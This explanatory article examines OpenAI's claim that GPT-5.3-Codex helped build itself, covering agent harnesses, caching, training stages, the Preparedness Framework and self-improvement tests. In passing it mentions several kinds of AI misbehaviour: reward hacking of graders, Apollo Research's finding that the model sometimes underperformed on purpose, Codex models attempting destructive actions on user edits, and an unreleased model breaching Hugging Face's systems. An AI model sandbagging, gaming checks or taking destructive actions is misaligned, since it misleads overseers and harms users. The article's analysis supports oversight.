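# GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's claim that it helped build itself

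## What OpenAI released on 5 February 2026

GPT-5.3-Codex is an artificial intelligence model for writing software and doing other work on a computer. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released it on 5 February 2026 to paying ChatGPT subscribers. They could use it only inside Codex, the company's coding agent, which people reach through a desktop app, a command line, code editors or the web. An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a code editor. OpenAI promised to add access later through its API, which lets outside developers call a model from their own software.

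Much of the attention went to one sentence near the top of OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026): "GPT‑5.3‑Codex is our first model that was instrumental in creating itself." OpenAI explained that the Codex team had used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results. The sentence could mean that the model was a useful tool, or that AI systems are starting to design better AI systems. Judging which requires some knowledge of what a coding agent does and how a laboratory makes one.

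### How a coding agent carries out a task

ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes an example in which a programmer asks Codex to fix a bug in a program's login code. The agent reads several files, runs the existing tests to see which fail, edits the code and runs the tests again. It then corrects a fault that an automatic style checker flagged and runs the tests one last time before handing over the change.

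The model does less of this than it seems to. It is a neural network that takes in text and produces text, and by itself it cannot open a file or run a test. The harness does that: it is the software around a model that feeds it context, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle as OpenAI's engineers built it:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. This holds the user's request along with general instructions, a list of the available tools, the folder the agent is working in and the actions that need the user's permission.
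2. The harness sends the prompt off, and OpenAI's servers convert it into tokens. A token is a chunk of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes as one unit.
3. The model produces new tokens, which amount either to a message for the user or to a request for a tool call, such as running the tests.
4. If the output is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
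5. If the output is a message, the loop ends and the user can reply.

In this design, the model carries over only what is in the prompt from one pass to the next, so the prompt keeps growing. If every pass adds k tokens, the servers receive k tokens on the first pass, 2k on the second and nk on the nth, for a total of kn(n+1)/2. A job of 100 passes therefore sends 5,050 × k tokens, although only 100 × k of them are new. OpenAI avoids most of the repeated work with a cache, which stores the computation for the part of the prompt that the servers have already processed. The cache works only if the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. Bolin recounts a bug in which Codex listed some of its tools in a varying order, which prevented the servers from reusing the stored computation. OpenAI later credited Codex with tracking down poor cache performance, among other jobs.

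A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and counted in tokens. One request can involve hundreds of tool calls, which can fill that window. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex summarises the earlier work so that the agent can continue, a process called compaction. Before release, the security firm Irregular tested the model with compaction every 100,000 tokens and up to 1,000 turns per challenge, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety and evaluation report published with the model.

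### How a laboratory makes such a model

A model of this kind starts with pretraining. Engineers train a neural network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve later predictions. People choose and filter the text, decide the network's size and design, and keep a very large number of chips running without faults. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language and code but is not yet very good at completing tasks.

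Reinforcement learning turns the model into an agent. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that results from mid-2023 gave the company confidence in training models to reason step by step. Most of the human effort in reinforcement learning goes into inventing tasks and graders. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), that earlier model's tasks included proposing changes to a codebase, reviewing code and building web pages. Some tasks are designed to correct unwanted behavior. OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made during a job. So it trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded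 the model for leaving those edits alone.

Staff and outside testers then evaluate what the model can do and what harm it could cause, often starting before training ends. OpenAI told the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that before launching GPT-4o in 2024, it gave more than 100 outside testers snapshots from different stages of training over several months. In the story of GPT-5.3-Codex, "early version" means this kind of snapshot, a copy of the model saved before training finished that can be used while later versions are still being trained.

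Deployment means making the model available to users. Engineers load it onto servers, adapt the harness to it, add chips when traffic rises and watch for faults and misuse. Employees usually get a model before the public does, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal and external deployment as separate steps with separate safeguards. Developers apply safety measures at every stage of development and deployment. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists current ones, from filtering the pretraining text to monitoring customers' use.

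OpenAI's claim covers training, evaluation and deployment. In each, an early version of the model would have worked like any other coding agent, inside a harness, on logs, code and test results, with no need to change its own weights directly. It could find a bug in the training software or explain an odd test score, and the people in charge could use that to improve the next version. "Creating itself" is therefore loose wording for an unfinished version helping with later ones. The announcement also credits much of the work to "Codex", the product's name, which leaves unclear which model was running at the time.

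### The Codex models and the weeks around the release

GPT-5.3-Codex followed a series of Codex models released in quick succession. GPT-5-Codex was the first to carry the GPT-5 name. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed on 18 November 2025 and was the first that OpenAI had trained specifically to work through compaction, which let it stay coherent over millions of tokens in a single task. OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex on 18 December. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes it as a version of the general model GPT-5.2 optimised for agentic coding.

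So customers had one model for code and another for general work. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex brought together GPT-5.2-Codex's skill at programming and the general model's reasoning and grasp of professional work, and ran 25% faster. It attributed the extra speed to improvements in its infrastructure and in the software that runs the model for users, so the 25% does not measure better reasoning or how much faster OpenAI was building models.

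The release dates show no sudden acceleration. GPT-5.2-Codex came one month after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI says helped build itself, came seven weeks after that. Release dates are a poor guide to development time, though, because projects overlap and companies choose when to launch.

Four events in early 2026 belong together:

- **January:** OpenAI made a deal with Cerebras, a company that designs chips for running AI models at high speed.
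- **Early February:** OpenAI launched the Codex app for Mac, a desktop program for directing several agents at once.
- **5 February:** OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had trained on Nvidia hardware and also ran on it. Its rival Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same day.
- **12 February:** OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a faster version that runs on Cerebras chips.

### OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities

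OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for testing models for severe risks and for the safeguards each risk level requires. The edition that applied in February 2026 is dated 15 April 2025. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two capability thresholds for each. A model with High capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while one with Critical capability opens a route with no precedent. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives a novice real help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and it can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. High models need adequate safeguards before release, while Critical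 models need them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to the company's leadership, which in practice means the chief executive or someone the chief executive names. The leadership appoints the panel's members and may decide without the panel, though the board of directors can reverse the decision. Outside experts can test and advise, but they have no vote. In August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)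 concedes that the company needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated a model as Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity. In February no OpenAI model had reached that level in any area.

### A weak and a strong reading of the claim

On the weak reading, "instrumental in creating itself" means that the model was a useful tool that people used in its own development, among other tasks. For decades, programmers have routinely used one version of a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, to build the next version, and nobody takes this for a compiler improving itself. However much time the model saves, people choose the problems and decide what to do with the answers.

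The strong reading of OpenAI's claim is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and the improved AI makes the next improvement faster. Suppose a new model takes ten weeks to build, and an AI assistant cuts that time by a fifth. If the help stays the same from then on, every later model takes eight weeks. If each model instead cuts a further fifth from the time its successor needs, the intervals run 8, 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1 weeks, and keep shrinking until something else limits them, such as a shortage of chips or the time that experiments take to run. Only the second case fits the definition. A list of tasks that early versions performed is not enough to show which case applies, because the first round of help looks the same in both.

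OpenAI had already defined the strong case in its framework. A model reaches Critical in self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the shortened time. High is a much lower bar. The model must help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

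On launch day, OpenAI stated in the system card that its tests ruled out even High for GPT-5.3-Codex. If those tests were sound, the strong reading was false in February 2026 by the company's own definition. The idea was not far-fetched, though. Seven months later, OpenAI was publicly tracking its progress towards that goal (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

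The weak reading still holds, but it could mean anything from a minor convenience to a large gain in speed, and the announcement gave no figure to narrow the range. OpenAI wrote that the size of the speed-up had left its staff "blown away", but did not say how long the work would have taken without the model.

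## What early versions did in building the final model

OpenAI supported its claim with four paragraphs of examples in the launch post. They describe about ten pieces of work that an AI system did on GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI added that it would be difficult to list every way in which Codex helps its staff. OpenAI variously called the system that did the work "early versions", "Codex" and "GPT-5.3-Codex". The difference matters because only an early version can have helped create the model in the sense that OpenAI's sentence suggests. If an older model did the work, one generation was helping the next, and the finished model arrived too late to help create itself.

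| Task | Stage | Name OpenAI used |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and debugging the training run | Training | Codex |
| Tracking patterns over the course of training | Training | Codex |
| Analysing the quality of interactions and proposing fixes | Training and evaluation | Codex |
| Building applications that compared the model with its predecessors | Evaluation | Codex |
| Writing classifiers to run over the alpha-test logs | Evaluation | GPT-5.3-Codex |
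| Building data pipelines and charts for the alpha test | Evaluation | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Summarising the alpha-test results | Evaluation | Codex |
| Optimising the harness and adapting it to the model | Deployment | Codex |
| Finding context-rendering bugs | Deployment | Codex |
| Tracing the cause of low cache hit rates | Deployment | Codex |
| Scaling clusters of chips during the launch | Deployment | GPT-5.3-Codex |

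OpenAI credited none of these tasks to an early version. It used that phrase only in general statements, for example that its team had worked with early versions to improve the training of later ones and to support their deployment.

"Codex" could well include an early version of GPT-5.3-Codex. Bolin uses the name for OpenAI's whole family of coding-agent products. Gabriel Chua, who works at OpenAI, divides Codex into a model, a harness and the "surfaces" through which people use them, in a passage quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2026). Neither definition specifies which model is in use. An engineer using Codex in January 2026 might have been running GPT-5.2-Codex or an unreleased version of its successor.

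The timing of the work gives some indication of which version did it. A training run has no usable snapshot when it begins, so if Codex watched the run from the start, an older model or a version from an earlier trial run must have done the first part of the job. An alpha test is a trial of unfinished software with a small group of users, so "GPT-5.3-Codex" must mean a pre-release version in that context. The alpha-test work, which was data analysis, is therefore the clearest case of an unreleased version helping with its own development.

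### Watching the training run

A training run can go wrong because a chip develops a fault, a process hangs or the storage slows down. It can also run smoothly but teach the model the wrong thing. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model may find a way to pass the grader's checks without doing the task, so its score rises while its work gets worse. Engineers watch charts and logs for signs of both problems.

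OpenAI's research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for this release. The company wrote that Codex also helped with more than infrastructure problems, including tracking patterns throughout training, but it did not describe any fault Codex found. An agent with this job could read the logs, check whether a sudden jump in a metric coincided with a code change, run a small test to reproduce the fault and draft a correction. People still decided what the run was for, which model to train and, as far as OpenAI's account shows, whether to stop or change the run.

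OpenAI wrote that Codex also provided "a deep analysis on interaction quality" and proposed fixes. The company did not define interaction quality, but the term presumably covers whether the model understood a request, gave up early or asked needless questions. An agent can judge these things by reading transcripts of the model at work. The fixes could have been new training tasks, a changed grader or a few extra lines in the model's instructions. Codex only proposed them, so someone on the research team had to choose which to adopt.

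Proposing fixes to the training is the task on the list that comes closest to designing the model. Finding a hung process saves time but leaves the final model much the same. A change to the training could alter how the model behaves, in which case an AI system would have shaped its successor as well as speeding up the work. OpenAI did not say whether any of the proposed fixes went into the final model. A detailed description of one adopted fix would have been stronger evidence for OpenAI's claim than the rest of the list.

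Codex also built what OpenAI called rich applications, which let human researchers see precisely how the model's behavior differed from that of earlier models. A simple version might show two models' transcripts for the same task side by side and mark where they differ. The researchers made the comparisons and drew the conclusions. The benefit is having the tool at all, since a team under time pressure will often do without one that takes a week to write.

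### Analysing the alpha test

During the alpha test, a researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model did per turn, meaning between one user message and the next, and how this affected productivity. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote several regex (regular expression) classifiers, which search text for set patterns, to estimate how often the agent asked for clarification, how users responded and how far each task had progressed. For example, a classifier might count every message containing "perfect" as a positive response. The model ran the classifiers over all the session logs and wrote a report. According to the report, people were happier with the new model, which made more progress per turn and asked fewer questions.

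The researcher chose the question but left the method to the model, which gave it more latitude than in a debugging job. The method was crude, since a pattern that looks for "problem" will count "no problem" as a complaint. Fewer clarifying questions may mean the agent understood its users better, or that it guessed more often. OpenAI published no counts and did not say whether anyone had compared the classifiers' output with a human reading of the same logs. Such a check would have been especially useful because the model was assessing itself, which is one of the safety risks of using a model in its own development.

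Other results from the alpha test looked strange. A data scientist worked with GPT-5.3-Codex to build new data pipelines (programs that collect, clean and arrange raw records for analysis) and to draw richer charts than the team's standard dashboards allowed. The data scientist then went through the results with Codex, which summarised the main findings from thousands of data points in under three minutes.

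Those three minutes are the only duration OpenAI gives in its examples. They cover the summary but not the time spent building the pipelines and checking the findings. OpenAI did not say how long a data scientist would have needed without the model. A person had also noticed that the results were odd, decided that new tools were worth building and, presumably, chosen which explanation to believe.

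### Fixing the harness and the cache

The engineering team used Codex to optimise the harness and adapt it to the new model. In the passage Willison quoted, Chua wrote that OpenAI trains Codex models with the harness present, so that they learn to use tools, check their work and cope with compaction inside it. How the model plans and recovers from failure in turn shapes the harness. An improvement to the harness can therefore help the current model immediately and also become part of a later model's training environment. OpenAI's specific examples, however, are of repairs.

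Engineers had started to see strange cases that affected users, and they used Codex to investigate them. Some turned out to be context-rendering bugs. "Rendering" here probably means the step Bolin describes, in which OpenAI's servers turn the harness's list of instructions, messages and tool results into a single prompt. If a tool result drops out or lands in the wrong place, the model works from a faulty record and may repeat a step or misread the task. To the user, the model seems stupid, although the fault is in the software around it.

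Codex also found the root cause of low cache hit rates. The hit rate is the share of a prompt for which the servers can reuse earlier computation. A worked example shows why a team would care. Suppose an agent makes 50 passes through its loop. The first prompt holds 10,000 tokens, and each later prompt is 2,000 tokens longer than the one before, so the last holds 10,000 + 49 × 2,000 = 108,000 tokens. Without a cache, the servers process every prompt from its beginning:

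10,000 + 12,000 + … + 108,000 = 50 × (10,000 + 108,000) / 2 = 2,950,000 tokens

With a perfect cache, they process each token once, for a total of 108,000 tokens, about 27 times fewer. The cost falls by less than that because the model still has to refer back to the stored text on every pass.

Even small cache failures greatly increase the number of tokens the servers must process. If the cache fails completely on only the last pass, the servers process 108,000 tokens for that pass instead of 2,000, which nearly doubles the total for the job. If they fail to reuse just a tenth of the reusable text, the total rises to 392,200 tokens, more than three and a half times the total with perfect caching.

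A miss happens when the earlier part of the prompt changes. Bolin says the usual causes are switching to another model mid-conversation, changing the available tools, and changing the working folder or the agent's permissions. To avoid some misses, Codex records a new folder or permission in a message at the end of the prompt and leaves the earlier text unchanged. Tools from outside servers are harder to handle because those servers can change their list of tools during a conversation.

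Tracing a low cache hit rate means comparing successive prompts, finding the first place where they differ and working back to the code responsible. This suits an agent well because the search is wide and tedious, and the result is easy to test by checking whether the hit rate recovers. OpenAI could therefore easily have published the hit rate before and after the repair, but it did not. A better hit rate makes the service cheaper and faster, and may free some chips for other work, but it does not make the model more capable.

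The last deployment task began with the launch. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was scaling GPU clusters, the groups of chips that run the model, to match surges in traffic and keep response times stable. OpenAI's systems did come under heavy load when the company advertised Codex during the Super Bowl, three days after the release, according to Every's *Transcript* of an interview with Thibault Sottiaux, then the head of Codex. But cloud operators have long automated this kind of scaling with simple rules, such as adding servers when the load passes a set level. OpenAI did not explain what the model contributed beyond such rules, or whether it could add chips without an engineer's approval. The model was already finished by then, so the task shows it helping to run itself rather than create itself.

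Sottiaux gave Every a more specific example than most in the launch post. He had set up a Codex job that runs several times a day, picks a file at random, and looks for a subtle bug to fix. It had recently found one in constrained sampling, the code that forces a model's output into a required format. He called most of these bugs latent, meaning they were outside the paths the software normally takes. He said that he would never have found them himself and that they took very little time to fix.

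### The case for a large speed-up

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it had been "amazing to watch how much faster" OpenAI could ship GPT-5.3-Codex by using the model itself, and that this was a sign of things to come. OpenAI reported that many of its researchers and engineers described their jobs as fundamentally different from two months earlier.

Andrew Ambrosino, who worked on the Codex app, told Every that OpenAI's researchers had adopted the app when it was barely usable and now used it for everything. Sottiaux added that this included training GPT-5.3-Codex. He said the heaviest users in the company were the people building Codex and its models, who could now "improve things at crazy speeds".

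*How Codex is built* (Gergely, 2026) reports that a typical engineer on the Codex team ran four to eight agents at once, on separate tasks such as reviewing code, building a feature, checking security and summarising a codebase. In meetings about Codex, engineers would start an agent on a question that had come up and look at what it found. The team estimated that Codex had generated more than 90% of the Codex app's code, roughly the share Anthropic reported for its own coding tool.

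The example closest to research comes from a post by Karel D'Oosterlinck, an OpenAI researcher who had spent $10,000 automating his work with Codex. In the passage that Willison (2026) quoted the day after the launch, D'Oosterlinck says Codex reads relevant discussions on the company's messaging system, fetches the experimental code that colleagues mention there and picks out useful changes. It writes up its findings with links to the sources, then sets up the experiment and chooses many of the hyperparameters, the settings researchers fix before training, such as how strongly each batch of examples adjusts the weights. He wrote that he could not have made those choices without much more effort.

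In *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution*, Nolan (2026) concluded from such reports that the models had reached "a recursive milestone" and were now materially helping to build more advanced versions of themselves.

These statements deserve some weight because they come from people who saw the work, and they agree with one another. But all of those people worked for the company selling the product, and several details support the claim about GPT-5.3-Codex less well than they seem to. Two months before the launch, in early December 2025, OpenAI had not yet released even GPT-5.2-Codex, so the change in people's jobs came with a series of models and a new desktop app, and the staff credited "Codex" in general. The 90% figure is a share of the code for the app through which people use the model. A share of code can be very different from a share of effort, because engineers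 who no longer type code still have to specify and check it. D'Oosterlinck's passage does not name the model he used or connect his experiment to the training of GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The case that this was ordinary software work

Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) made the most direct objection on launch day. Some headlines had already announced that Codex "built itself", which the article called an overstatement, pointing out that OpenAI had made no such claim. It added that managing deployments, debugging and handling test results resembled what some other business software companies were already doing with AI. The Decoder, an AI news site, stayed closer to OpenAI's wording in its headline, which said only that the model had helped.

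Ars Technica's comparison with ordinary software work fits most of the list. A bank that runs a large website also has caches, traffic surges, logs and puzzling test results, and an agent could help with all of them. The comparison fits the training work less well. Few software companies need to monitor a reinforcement-learning run or find out why a model's behavior has changed since the last version. Proposing fixes for such behavior is more specific to AI development than scaling servers is.

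Ordinary work might also matter a great deal in a laboratory because, if each experiment takes less time, researchers can run more of them and reach a better model sooner. This reason comes from a later history of Codex, *How Codex Happened*, which Dan Shipper published in Every in October 2026 after interviewing six people central to the project. *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), 机器之心's Chinese account of Shipper's article, reports that Sottiaux had spent most of his career building research infrastructure, the shared code with which researchers run, evaluate and reproduce experiments. He began working on coding agents in December 2024 to speed up OpenAI's own infrastructure and research. His team trained an internal agent on the company's code repository, and researchers used it every day. They used the models to run experiments, built stronger models from the results and used those for better experiments,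 a process OpenAI's engineers called "bootstrapping".

Shipper's history shows that OpenAI was already using coding models to help make better ones more than a year before it announced GPT-5.3-Codex as a "first." The new development in February 2026 may have been that unfinished versions of a model had become good enough to help with that same model before its release. This shorter feedback loop was probably useful, but it continued a well-established practice.

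Ars Technica's correction and Altman's enthusiasm can both be right, because Ars Technica described the kind of work the model did and Altman described how much time it saved. Speeding up dull work can save a lot of time if that work takes up most of a project. Suppose a model takes ten weeks to build, and coding and debugging fill three of them. An agent that does this part ten times faster cuts the project to 7.3 weeks. If coding and debugging fill eight of the ten weeks, the same agent cuts it to 2.8. OpenAI listed the tasks but did not say how much of the schedule they took up, so either result is possible.

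Checking code can also reduce the gain. Asked what would hold the team back next, Sottiaux told Every that the obvious bottleneck was how fast people could verify code, and that colleagues were complaining about having too much to review. Engineers had to review both the code their own agents wrote and the code their colleagues' agents wrote. The team was already using AI for part of this work. Gergely reports that it had trained a model specifically for code review, and that about nine in ten of the model's comments pointed to a valid issue, which Sottiaux said was at least as good as the rate for human reviewers. That rate doesn't measure how many faults the model misses.

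### What would have counted as evidence

Besides leaving out any measure of the time saved, OpenAI described no case in which the model chose a direction for research.

OpenAI could have given a figure for the speedup. Six days after the launch, Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, described another OpenAI project, a software product that his team had built over five months without writing any code by hand. The team estimated that this took about a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken. The estimate is weak evidence, because no second team built the product by hand and the models inside Codex changed during the project. Still, readers can see which two things Lopopolo compared and dispute the comparison, which they cannot do with Altman's "how much faster".

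Modest evidence would be enough to support the weak reading, that the model was a useful tool. OpenAI could have listed a few bugs, with the date of each, the model version that found it and the fix an engineer accepted. To measure the benefit, it could have randomly assigned debugging jobs to engineers with and without the model and timed how long each job took to reach an accepted fix, including review time. It would also have helped to report a measured result, as OpenAI did for a later model in July 2026. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to optimise the software that serves the GPT-5.6 models and cut the cost of serving them by up to 20%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI部署GPT-5.6优化自身推理性能，端到端服务成本降低20%* (2026). The 20% is a best case, and cutting the cost of serving a model is much less than improving the model itself, but no item on the February list has a comparable figure for a named model and a defined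 job.

The strong reading, recursive self-improvement, would require different evidence, showing that the model contributed to the decisions that make its successors more capable. For example, it might suggest a training method that nobody on the team had proposed, test it and produce a gain that remained in the final model. D'Oosterlinck's account provides partial evidence, since Codex chose settings and selected useful changes from colleagues' code, but it did this within an experiment that a researcher had already decided to run.

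The Codex team's leaders said that people made that kind of decision. Sottiaux's example in Every was compaction. Users complained that the agent lost too much context when it summarised its earlier work, and the team decided to train the model to do this well. *Codex技术大佬亲自揭秘* (茄子, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Ambrosino thought the bottleneck in making software had moved from building features to choosing among them, because building had become so easy. Sottiaux took a similar view later in the year. According to 龙, in *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*, he expected AI to take over checking code for correctness and security, and wanted people to focus on what a piece of work was meant to achieve and whether it was worth doing. Both were talking mainly about software products, where a good choice depends on what users want. Choosing a research direction may prove easier to automate,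 since an experiment can show whether the choice was right.

The strong reading also requires the help to grow from one generation to the next, so a model that chose good experiments would not be enough. To show that growth, OpenAI would have needed to compare the time GPT-5.2-Codex saved in making GPT-5.3-Codex with the time GPT-5.3-Codex saved in making its successor, with similar numbers of staff and chips each time. In February 2026, only the first measurement was possible.

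## How it did on tests of AI research, and what OpenAI measured later

OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3-Codex had helped create itself, and on the same day published test results, which it interpreted as ruling out High capability in AI self-improvement. The model could therefore help build its own final version without being as good as one capable engineer.

Part of the trouble is that OpenAI defines High in two different ways. The system card describes it as equivalent to a "performant mid-career research engineer", while the Preparedness Framework defines it as the effect of giving every researcher such an engineer as an assistant. A model could meet one definition without meeting the other, because the first concerns what the model can do and the second concerns how much researchers gain from it. A model that is worse than a good engineer at almost everything might still save a researcher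 more time than a human assistant would, because it answers immediately and the researcher can run eight copies of it. To apply the framework's definition directly, OpenAI would have had to measure how much faster its researchers worked, a figure the launch post doesn't give. It relied instead on two tests of the model working alone, Monorepo-Bench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A.

### Monorepo-Bench: changing OpenAI's own code

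A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review before it joins the shared code. In Monorepo-Bench, the model has to reproduce changes of this kind in a large internal repository. Each attempt runs as follows:

1. The evaluators restore the code to its state before the change and give the agent a prompt describing what has to change.
2. The agent edits the files, using command-line tools and Python.
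3. The evaluators run unit tests, small programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as it should. The agent has not seen them, and the attempt succeeds only if every test for that task passes.

The tests are hidden, so the agent cannot write code just to pass them. The setting is also realistic, since the agent has to find its way around a real company's code. But people write the prompts, the tests and any hints, so a person has already decided that the change is worth making and explained what it involves. Unit tests also cannot show whether a colleague would have accepted the code, since badly written code can pass them all.

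OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex performed close to GPT-5.2-Codex and to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the general model's reasoning version, on Monorepo-Bench. This result fits poorly with the launch story, because Monorepo-Bench is the closer of the two tests to the everyday engineering that early versions reportedly did. If unfinished versions of GPT-5.3-Codex really helped far more than older models could, most of the gain must have come from something the test leaves out. The model ran faster, users could redirect it in the middle of a job, and staff had a new desktop app for directing several agents at once, all of which may have contributed. Or perhaps GPT-5.2-Codex could have done most of the same jobs.

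### OpenAI-Proof Q&A: problems that cost a team more than a day

OpenAI-Proof Q&A is much harder. It consists of 20 problems that OpenAI staff ran into, each of which delayed a major project by at least a day, hence the name. Some affected the outcome of large training runs or launches. A typical problem might be an unexplained drop in performance, a strange training metric or a subtle bug in the code.

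The evaluators give the model the code and records from the original work, and the model has to find and explain the root cause. OpenAI grades the answers "pass@1", which scores the model on a single attempt, not the best of several.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2-Codex. The test has 20 problems, each worth five percentage points, so a small difference may come down to a single problem. If two equally good models each had a one-in-ten chance of solving any given problem, they would tie about 21% of the time, and the newer one would score lower about 39% of the time. If the chance were one in two, the newer one would score lower about 44% of the time.

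Both models worked on the same problems, so the useful comparison is on those that only one of them solved. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that solved any of these. If there were five and the older model solved them all, the newer model's score would be 25 points lower. That is more than a slight drop, yet luck would produce it one time in 32. OpenAI may have averaged several attempts at each problem. That would reduce the effect of luck in any one run, but it would not make 20 old problems a better sample of the problems a laboratory faces.

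Even so, the drop needed explaining, and OpenAI wrote only one sentence about it. OpenAI was presenting GPT-5.3-Codex as its most capable coding agent, so it is odd that the model did worse than its predecessor at diagnosing faults in research code. The cause could be chance, training that improved other skills at the expense of this one, or the model performing below its ability. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose in other question-and-answer tests. The obvious check is to read the new model's attempts at the problems that only its predecessor solved. There can't be many, since the test has only 20 problems. In biology, OpenAI already guards against mistaking unwillingness for inability by counting refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It described no equivalent step for self-improvement.

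Another difficulty is that a low score on these problems may not rule out High. They are in the test because they held up OpenAI's staff for more than a day, so one mid-career engineer, given a single attempt, might do badly too. OpenAI's account of the test includes no human score and no score at which a model would have counted as High. The test also has only 20 problems. If a model solved two of them, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32% at the usual 95% level of confidence. That would rule out the model matching an engineer who solves most such problems, but not one who solves a quarter of them.

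### Easy faults and hard ones

A model can score low on problems like these and still be very useful. Suppose a training run produces 500 faults, and a person would need one hour to fix each of 480 of them and thirty hours to fix each of the other 20. Fixing them all would take 480 + 600 = 1,080 hours. An agent that fixed every easy fault and none of the hard ones would save 480 hours, or 44% of the work, but it would score zero on OpenAI-Proof Q&A if the test consisted of the 20 hard faults. Its users would be right to call it instrumental, even though they would still have to fix those 20 faults themselves.

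Supervision widens the gap between a model's usefulness at work and its test scores. When engineers used Codex before the launch, they chose the job, read the answer and could send the agent back to try again. A wrong diagnosis that points to the right file may save an engineer an afternoon, but it gets no credit on a test of finding root causes. So a model can contribute to many parts of its own development while failing at most of the problems that delay a laboratory.

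That resolves the conflict in favour of the weak reading, that GPT-5.3-Codex was a useful tool. There is also little reason to call it the "first", because it did about as well as its predecessor or slightly worse on the two tests OpenAI chose to measure AI research ability.

### The "research intern" of September 2026

Seven months later, OpenAI published the sort of measurements it had left out in February. In *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, it announced that it had met a goal set the previous autumn of having an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI used this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI systems behave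 as people intend), still under human supervision.

Because that definition specifies "well-defined" work "under human direction", an intern in this sense does not choose the research. OpenAI wrote that people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The definition includes no success rate, so a system could qualify by finishing some multi-day tasks while failing at many others.

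The evidence on how much researchers used agents is stronger than anything OpenAI offered in February. By OpenAI's account, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, made only modest use of agents at the start of 2026, a month before the company called GPT-5.3-Codex instrumental in creating itself. In the months between that claim and June, agents still ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at API prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The research organisation was then running 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. These figures measure activity, so they include time and computation that agents spent without making progress.

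OpenAI sorted the agents' output tokens by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scheme divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the output. Token counts are an imperfect guide to the work, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence and the project's code ten thousand lines. Still, the pattern fits the jobs in the launch post, none of which involved choosing a direction.

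Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers with experiments that would not run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel staffed by people. This is some of the best evidence because it is much closer to a measured effect than a claim about "how much faster". It shows that researchers needed less of a kind of help that used to take up colleagues' time.

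Researchers also ran more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the data began in January 2025. OpenAI warned against attributing all of the increase to agents, because its supply of chips had grown a lot over the same period.

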